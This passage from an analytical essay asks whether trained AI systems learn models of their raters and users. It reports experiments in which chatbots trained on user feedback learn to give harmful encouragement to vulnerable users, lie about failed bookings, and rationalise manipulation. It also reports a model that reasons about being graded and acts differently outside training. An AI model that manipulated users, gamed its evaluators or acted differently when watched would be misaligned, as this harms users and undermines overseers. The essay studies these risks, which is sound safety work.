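A policy might still absorb some of the reward model during training. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in small language models. They studied "learned feedback patterns", which they define as the changes training makes to a network's original internal activity that help its outputs score better.

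In the first experiment, the models continued film reviews and earned higher rewards for positive words. The rewards came from VADER, a list of words scored from −4 to +4, where each score is the average of ten human ratings. After training, the researchers picked the five layers of one type that had changed most and tried to recover the scores from their activity.

The probes recovered the ratings only weakly. The best of three models gave a rank correlation of 0.093 between the predicted and actual ratings. If there are no ties, this means a probe puts two randomly chosen words in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations for the other two models were smaller and could easily be due to chance. The probes were better at distinguishing positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative words.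 Still, one probe rated "precious" at −0.81, while the annotators had rated it 2.7.

In a second set of experiments, Marks and colleagues trained some models to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic, then tested whether probes could distinguish text that the training would have rewarded from text that it would have penalised. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate for every model, far better than in the first set. But this doesn't establish that the feedback put the information there. The two kinds of training rewarded opposite kinds of text, so probes that simply detected toxicity would do equally well on both, and a language model can learn to recognise toxicity from ordinary text before anyone rates its answers. Ruling this out would require a comparison with probes on the same models before this training.

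The researchers also tested whether the models used features of their internal activity that seemed relevant to the film-review task. GPT-4 picked out the features, and the researchers switched them off. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. Without figures for switching off randomly chosen features, it is hard to say how much of the fall was specific to the task.

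At best, these networks encode something the raters liked and make some use of it. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they represent the raters themselves. A feature that detects positive words would be the same whether the annotators had enjoyed those words or a program had counted them. The experiments therefore do little to support the view that the model of people lies in the weights. However, the networks were small and the VADER annotators never varied, so training did not reward learning more.

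### Users whom the system can distinguish

The best evidence for a model in the weights comes from Williams and Carroll, whose simulated users did vary. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model already trained to behave safely. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. A second language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the therapist model on both groups, and repeated the process.

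The therapy chatbot could also read notes about each user. The vulnerable users, who would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, had notes suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The other users' notes suggested that they were independent. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the trained model gave harmful encouragement to a vulnerable user and proper advice to a user who differed only in these traits.

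Because the word "gullible" might have revealed which users to target, Williams and Carroll also tried a version in which users differed only in their favourite colour. Vulnerable users had belongings such as a lucky red armband, and the others had blue ones. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than in the version with gullible users. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

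In another version, the opening messages and notes were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by their replies during the conversation. Half the users were vulnerable. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of conversations with the others, so it had evidently learned to tell the two groups apart by their replies, though not very well. By the measure used earlier for frames, its behaviour carried about 0.23 bits of information about the user's type, out of a possible 1.

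This model does well on the four tests. It kept its behaviour after training stopped, and it changed its advice when the kind of user changed, without any change to its weights. It also handled users it had not encountered in training. No starting situation appeared twice in training, and the harmful behaviour carried over easily to types of problem that the researchers had left out, and in some cases to quite different tasks. For example, a model that had learned to nudge users towards harmful choices also lied consistently about failed bookings.

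Williams and Carroll did not probe or alter the model's internals, so the evidence for encoding is indirect. No one has shown which variable distinguished the two types of user. The model may also have been able to state some of what it knew. When the researchers asked another version to reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often wrote of manipulating users for the users' own good. Williams and Carroll warn that such reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answers.

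The colour version also partly supports the relation answer, because liking red was connected to being easy to exploit only through the way the researchers had built the training population. An inspector who found a "likes red" variable in the weights would have no reason to think it had anything to do with vulnerability. The frozen system would probably also give harmful advice to an independent person wearing a red armband, and would then be wrong about its evaluator.

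A change in the proportion of vulnerable users could cause a similar error. Suppose the model that had only the conversation as evidence was trained with half its users vulnerable, then moved to a population in which 2% were. If its rates of harmful behaviour stayed at 75% with vulnerable users and 20% with others, only about 7% of its harmful conversations would be with vulnerable users. The rest would be with people who would have given it bad ratings. Williams and Carroll expect the rates to depend on the mix of users, which implies that more training would correct the error. If the weights were frozen, the error would remain.

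The simulation limits what these results show about real products. The simulated users followed their prompts, and in most settings the same kind of language model played both user and assistant, so the assistant may have partly learned the quirks of a language model rather than those of people. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting harmful choices led to good experiences, which the researchers call unrealistic. They did no experiments with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They argue that the danger requires only a small minority of people who reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. The experiments show that training can put a usable model of evaluators into the weights, but not how often this happens.

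Williams and Carroll point out that an AI model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will score its answer. Unless annotators talk to it themselves and give something away, it can exploit only weaknesses common among them. This explains why the robot hand didn't need a model of people.

### A variable for being graded

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one large commercial model, reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words. This awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity away from this awareness, the model communicated differently in coding tasks.

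Habit alone does not easily explain these results. A habit like the hand's pose would continue in an empty room, but this internal state weakened when the setting looked less like training. The steering result also suggests that the model uses this state. The effects may not be large, since Anthropic said that in an earlier model, Opus 4.8, the tendency to reason about grading had only modest effects on behaviour. The grader in a coding task may also be a program that runs tests, so an internal state that represents being graded is not necessarily a model of people. It could become part of one if the AI also learned what human graders tend to miss.

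### Raters who respond to the learner

Evaluators also adapt to the system, although the discussion so far has treated their taste as fixed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

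The dog could not learn. For the first two rounds, it followed a programmed route that was bad, all right or good, depending on the group. In the third round, the dog took the same mediocre route in every group, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The researchers compared the ratings for the dog's first step in that round.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating | Median rating |
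|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| All right | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage over what the learner usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10. If it always takes the worst route, it gets a rating of 5 for trying the middle one, but if it always takes the best, the same choice gets −5. Praise for the best route also falls to zero as the dog learns to take it every time.

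This complicates the earlier proof that one can recover the raters' scores from the policies before and after training, because it assumes that each answer has one score. If engineers praise a plain but sound frame in the first week and complain about it in the tenth, no single set of scores fits both reactions. The weights then combine reactions to several versions of the system, and only the training records could separate those reactions. Comparisons between two outputs are probably less affected than ratings on a scale, since the rater sees both outputs at once, but a rater's idea of what to look for can still change.

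It also supports a stronger version of the view that the model lies in the training loop. The trainers had formed expectations from the dog's earlier behaviour, and these affected their feedback. In ordinary training, that feedback would change the learner, which would change the trainers' expectations. Training a different dog on the recorded ratings would not reproduce this process, because its trainers would have responded to that dog differently.

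### Inspection and new people

None of the three answers fits every case. The training loop produced the hand's pose, and calling that pose a model of viewers would overstate what the weights contained. The therapist's ability to pick out vulnerable users was in its weights in every sense that matters to those users. The relation answer best explains what makes such a variable about people, but a company doesn't need to settle that question to find out whether its product can manipulate customers.

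The difference affects what an inspector can find. An inspector who has only the finished weights has a reasonable chance of detecting a variable that distinguishes between people, especially if they can vary the people in the input and watch the internal activity. Ordinary behavioural tests may not be enough. When 2% of users were vulnerable, Williams and Carroll's models scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

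Habits that suit a panel's blind spots are much harder to find in the weights. Wen and colleagues' probe failed on a model whose outputs fooled people, and that model may have had no variable representing deception for the probe to detect. To find out what the frame model learned from its raters, an inspector would do better with the starting weights, the reward model, the ratings and a record of what the raters could see. The reward model is especially useful because the inspector can give it two equally strong frames, one symmetrical and one not, and see which it scores higher. New reviewers with different blind spots would also help, as the white lines did with the robot hand.

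Whether the finished system could adapt to a new person depends largely on its input. A frame model that receives only loads and spans will treat every engineer alike until someone retrains it. A language model can adapt even with frozen weights. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites evidence that learning from examples in a prompt can work much like further training. If a user tells such a model that today's reviewer dislikes symmetry, it may well adjust its output at once, which Kenton and colleagues say a frozen policy in general cannot do.

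The weights also stay frozen only until the next update. If a company keeps training on its customers' ratings, the customers are part of the training loop, and a frame model that couldn't adapt to a new engineer between updates may do so at the next one.

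## Whether a restricted design can keep human models out

A company that stops training on its customers' ratings still relies on other people to write the data, score the outputs and decide which version to keep. The strictest designs remove nearly all of these people from the training loop, while looser ones keep some because the task seems to need them.

### Learning Go with and without human games

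DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and never learned from a human game.

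In each position, AlphaGo Zero searches ahead, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger. The rules of Go are the exact checker.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. Still, leaving out human data evidently didn't make AlphaGo Zero weaker.

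A program also chose among versions. Every new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. (An equally strong network would do this about 2% of the time.) No engineer's idea of a good move affected that choice. People still picked the type of network, and Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built in: the rules, a scoring method, the grid and the board's symmetries.

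Even so, AlphaGo Zero's play partly resembles human play. The program rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, although it later preferred previously unknown variations. A probe of its network might therefore predict professionals' moves with some success. But professionals and AlphaGo Zero both found moves that work under the same rules, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

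To separate the two explanations, imagine that professionals had always favoured different openings. AlphaGo would have learned from different games and ended up with different weights, but AlphaGo Zero would not. If $W$ is AlphaGo Zero's weights, $H$ is the habits of human players, and $G$ is the rules and everything else the engineers fixed in advance, then

$$I(W;H\mid G)=0.$$

When Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in 2021, audience member Donald Hobson suggested a similar measure, mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero has no model of Go players, even though its moves correlate with theirs.

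This method works only for a very narrow range of tasks. AlphaGo Zero could use it because a program can apply the rules of Go perfectly and play any position to the end. Hobson observed that such methods suit problems a computer could solve by brute force given unlimited time. A simulator can similarly give a frame model feedback on whether a frame will stand up, but nobody has complete rules for a good bridge. Garrabrant hoped that researchers could turn more of science into problems of this kind, but admitted he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

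### Theorem provers that start from human text

Mathematics also has an exact checker in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trying to prove 80 million problems in Lean. Translating problems into Lean by hand is slow, so DeepMind automated it. On a hard problem, AlphaProof also trains on variants of that problem before it answers.

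The kernel removes the need for human ratings, but provers often start as language models that have learned from mathematics and code written by people. Checking the proofs doesn't remove what they learned there. If two proofs are both valid, the checker gives them the same score, so the formula for the best policy implies that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

Suppose a new prover gives a valid proof by induction 6% of the time, a valid proof by contradiction 2% of the time and a faulty proof otherwise. If heavy training eliminates the faulty proofs, the best policy uses induction 75% of the time and contradiction 25%, which is the same three-to-one ratio. If the network learned from textbook authors to favor induction, that preference remains even with perfect checking. Real training may shift the ratio by accident, but the score doesn't favor either method.

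This leak does little to weaken an audit, because the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, however persuasive it looks. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and a prover that also wrote the statement could in principle exploit a careless reader. The text used for initial training matters more for the risk of manipulation. A language model trained on much of the internet has learned a good deal about people, and a valid proof is no evidence that later training on proofs has erased that knowledge.

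A team could instead start its prover from random weights. This would be difficult, because selection can only reward proofs that the network produces, and a random network will hardly ever produce one for a difficult theorem. Shah thought, more broadly, that learning general reasoning through something like evolution would be much harder than learning it from people, so developers would usually have their systems learn from people.

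### AlphaFold and the choice of what to measure

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from shapes that laboratories had determined by experiment. A protein folds the same way whoever studies it, so these measurements reflect people's tastes far less than ratings do. But people chose which proteins to study, perhaps because they mattered in medicine or were easy to crystallise.

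Whether such choices distort what a system learns depends on how people make them. Let $x$ be a protein's sequence and $y$ its shape. If researchers choose proteins only by looking at the sequence, then

$$P(y\mid x,\text{chosen})=P(y\mid x),$$

so an ideal learner would reach the same predictions whichever proteins they chose. A real system will be more accurate on the kinds of protein that interested people, which reveals something about those people but doesn't bias the answers towards what they like.

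The equation fails if the choice depends on the result. Suppose half of a group of molecules bind to a protein, and chemists publish every molecule that binds but only a quarter of those that don't. Then 80% of the published molecules bind, and a system trained on these data partly learns what chemists publish. Something similar could affect AlphaFold, because floppy proteins are hard to crystallise, so the data will contain too few of them.

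In medicinal chemistry, people's choices seem to have a large influence. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological effects, to train a classifier to predict from a molecule's structure alone which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. Its top five predictions included a correct author 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for predictions based on how much each author had published. They kept molecules with the same core structure from appearing in both the training and test data, so the classifier was not just recognising close copies.

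Blevins and Quigley then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. It received the name of the protein and the first model's predictions about the author, but not the molecule's structure. Its AUROC was 0.652, almost the same as the 0.656 of a model that received the structure. They conclude that a model can do well on this benchmark by learning which laboratories work on which targets.

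This conclusion may be too strong. The guesses about authors came from the molecules' structure, and Blevins and Quigley found that simple probes could recover many structural features from those guesses. The second model may therefore have used some chemical information indirectly. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing on molecules from authors who don't appear in the training data, which would help settle this. The same test on AlphaFold, with laboratories in place of authors, could show how much it depends on human choices.

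Physical data are a reasonable compromise for a designer. They cost more than text because somebody has to run each experiment, but they let a system learn about things that no exact checker covers. A team could further reduce the information about people in the data by randomly choosing some of the proteins or molecules it measures, though most random molecules would be useless as drugs.

### Scoring results but not reasoning

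Where people must do the scoring, developers can still have them score only the final answer (results feedback) and not how the system reached it (process feedback). If engineers score a frame model's calculations as well as its frames, they will probably favour steps that they find easy to follow, and the model will learn something about how engineers think.

Shah began the 2021 conversation doubting that this mattered much. He proposed a scale of human modelling from 0 to 10, and thought a system's place on it depends mainly on its task, not on who gives the feedback. People could train a system to do physics without teaching it much about people, whereas a system for sales or marketing would have to learn about customers no matter who trained it.

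Garrabrant replied that human oversight reintroduces human models. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's method in which people break hard questions into easier ones and an AI learns from the combined work. Even if the question is about differential equations, the people have to judge whether the reasoning is going well, and that judgment involves much more of human nature than the equations do.

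Shah accepted this. He said that results can be fairly independent of people, but that nobody seems to have a correct, human-independent way to judge a process, so feedback on a process will carry a lot of information about whoever gives it. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about humans tenfold in physics and add 1% in sales. He made up the numbers, but the contrast is plausible. By the end, he said he had started with a stronger claim than he now held.

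Process feedback doesn't have to come from people. Lean checks a proof step by step, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses it to give a prover process feedback. Garrabrant also thought people might follow instructions so strict that well-meaning aliens could replace them with little effect. The feedback would then carry little information about people in particular. Hobson objected that even people solving equations would leak information through side channels, and Garrabrant agreed that in theory they would.

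Giving up process feedback creates a safety problem as well as a practical one, because a system that learns only from results may reach them by a method nobody understands. Garrabrant regarded this as a different kind of risk from human modelling, and wanted researchers to work on both because he couldn't tell which was worse.

Their main disagreement was about oversight. Garrabrant thought that with decades of work, people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about people, but he had no hope of their learning to tell whether it was doing so to help or to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about this, so he saw less reason to give up the help of process feedback. Neither offered evidence that would settle the disagreement. The failure of Wen and colleagues' probe gives Garrabrant's view some support, but they tried one method on one model.

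### Keeping the system ignorant of people

A looser design lets people train the system but withholds information about what people are like. Christiano analysed this idea in 2021. He worried that an AI trained by people to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Training would reward both about equally wherever people know the answer, so it may produce prediction if that is easier to learn.

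This could happen if the AI reuses a model of people it already has. Suppose the frame model has learned from old inspection reports how inspectors describe bridges. When someone asks whether a frame is safe, it could answer with whatever an inspector would write. Christiano agreed that an AI with no information about people could not do this. But he thought that in practice some information would always leak in, because human artefacts reveal how their makers think. A moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him uncomfortable.

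An AI can also learn how people see the world from its training answers alone, even if developers hide all other information about people. The AI has its own description of the world, perhaps in terms of stresses in thousands of beams, but the questions use human concepts such as "safe" or "cracked", so it has to learn to translate between them. It could learn a translation that gives what people would believe after seeing the available evidence, which differs from the truth whenever the evidence misleads people.

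Christiano also objected to any plan whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from a learning system that keeps improving. Security engineers have a similar rule against relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood both people and its own training, though he said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

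Developers would also have difficulty checking that the hiding had worked. They could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first one's internal activity, and then train the first to prevent this. But the second network might learn those facts for itself, as noted in the discussion of Christiano's analysis. The developers also couldn't measure mutual information, as they could with two panels of raters, because no one can repeat the training in a world where people are different.

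### Removing text about people

Developers who start from human text can still remove part of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text related to biological weapons. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents, and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The resulting models had little knowledge of the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

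The models were also fairly resistant to further training on the missing material, withstanding 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. A frame model that had never been trained on material about people might likewise use a note describing its reviewers.

Other studies suggest that filtering can be made more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge token by token, which harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. This method could remove the anecdotes about physicists from a physics article and keep the physics. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times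 as much medical text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. By this measure, filtering alone gives limited protection against later training, including training on customers' ratings.

Text about people is much harder to remove than text about pathogens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of its pretraining data. A filter for text about people would presumably flag most of the web. The remaining text would still have human authors. A model could identify many of the people who wrote Geva and colleagues' questions, even though the questions were about science.

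O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably produced safer models. They suspect that filtering doesn't work well for tendencies, such as toxicity, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. Tacit human models seem closer to tendencies, so filtering may not work well for them either. A fact about a virus might appear on a few hundred pages, while the habit of sounding confident is in nearly everything people write.

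### Data written by another AI

Using an AI instead of people to write the data may not keep models of people out of the new system, because the AI may pass on what it learned from people, even through data that seem unrelated to them.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

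Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose a little extra training gives the teacher its trait and moves its weights to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

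$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, unless the teacher's change has no effect on numbers. The student may also pick up the love of cats, because that is part of $\Delta$. A student with a different starting point is not guaranteed to move towards the teacher, since the same change in its weights could have a different effect.

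Several experiments support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student model got better at counting letters after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The same method failed with a student from another model family, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

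Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many were more likely to name the animal than any control student was. The table gives their results for the Pythia models and for transfer between Pythia and OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
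|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually much weaker. It also seems to depend on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model when they trained all of its weights.

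A filter that looks for suspicious content would have trouble stopping such transfer. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia, these lists retained 40–92% of the effect, although no single list contained anything for a filter to detect. In OLMo, they retained much less.

None of these experiments transferred a rater's taste, so their relevance to human models is an inference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most studies can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference for an animal or just the concept of it. If a taste for confident answers can transfer in the same way, a company that trains a copy of a chatbot on mathematics problems written by the original may pass on what the original's raters liked.

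A system that starts from random weights should be safer from this leak. Tang and colleagues found that students taken from very early in pretraining acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with strong preferences. But a system with no pretraining would have to learn everything from the AI-written data, including any ordinary human habits those data contain. The games AlphaGo Zero plays against itself don't have this problem because no human text was used to produce them.

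### STEM AI and Scientist AI

STEM AI, from Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals, combines several of these restrictions. Developers would train it only on technical subjects and use transparency tools to confirm that it never thinks about anything else. The tools are essential because technical data alone don't keep out models of people, as the cases of chemistry and science questions suggest. Hubinger also warns that a system that stays within its subject could still build another system that doesn't.

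Shah thought that STEM AI's ignorance of people would keep it fairly safe if it were only somewhat more capable than humans. He was far more afraid of a much more capable version. If that system had goals of its own, it might seek more resources and quickly learn about the people in its way. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on STEM AI forever. He wanted to use it for a limited period to produce technology that would make the remaining problems easier.

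Even a system that knows nothing specific about people might reason about agents in general. Garrabrant worried that such a system might try to outwit whoever was running it without knowing that they were human, though human modelling worried him more. He was unsure whether a very capable system could avoid reasoning about agents at all.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would learn from what people write but treat their statements as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to imitate. Its training would not reward it for pleasing people. One part of the system would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

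Such a system would need a model of people, which could improve its answers. Suppose an engineer calls 95% of safe frames safe. She also calls 60% of unsafe frames safe if they are symmetrical, but only 20% if they are not. If half of the symmetrical frames and half of the asymmetrical ones are safe, a frame she approves has a 61% chance of being safe if it is symmetrical and an 83% chance if it is not. Scientist AI could learn to give her approval less weight when a frame is symmetrical, whereas RLHF on her ratings would teach a system to produce more symmetrical frames.

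The proposal thus tries to separate knowing what people like from being rewarded for providing it. This addresses much of the audit worry, as long as the developers don't choose among versions by how agreeable the answers are. It protects less against manipulation, because the system would still contain information about people, which it could use if somebody gave it goals or if goals emerged in training. Bengio and colleagues rely on the system having no goals, and a developer would need a way to verify this that doesn't depend on the system being ignorant of people.

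### What the task gives away

AlphaGo Zero comes closest to having no model of people, but people invented Go and decided that a computer should play it. People also wrote many of the problems that theorem provers are trained on, and an engineer who asks for a bridge reveals to the system that people want to cross something. Kumar and Garrabrant's point about puzzles applies most strongly to those built to stand in for practical problems.

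One commenter on their proposal went further, arguing that nearly all practical concepts are human ones and that quantum field theory may be the only exception. Another replied that if a definition of "human-independent" leaves only fundamental physics, the definition is wrong, because the aim was to avoid particular dangers. That seems right, since knowing that bridges are for crossing doesn't make a system better at deceiving an inspector. The first commenter's better point was that trying to remove all human modelling might leave systems that do less of it but do it implicitly, where it is harder to see.

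Shah objected that keeping human models out would make a system less useful. An AI could do a vast number of things, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful AI obtains the most bits and interprets them correctly, but an AI that knows very well what people want already understands people well. A system that avoids this understanding has fewer bits to work with, so Shah expected its usefulness to be capped in many domains.

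The argument is strongest where nobody can write down what they want. The rules of Go, by contrast, specify everything that matters for winning. A client can also specify that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes, which rules out many designs while revealing almost nothing about how the client judges or errs. But if the client also wants a bridge that people will enjoy walking across, somebody has to supply information about people, either by turning that wish into measurements or by giving the system examples to learn from.

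Shah doubted that developers would accept the loss. A company that kept human models out could fall behind competitors that didn't, unless they all agreed to the same limits or the company was far enough ahead to wait. He still favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering before sales and marketing, because the technical work gives a system less reason to learn about people.
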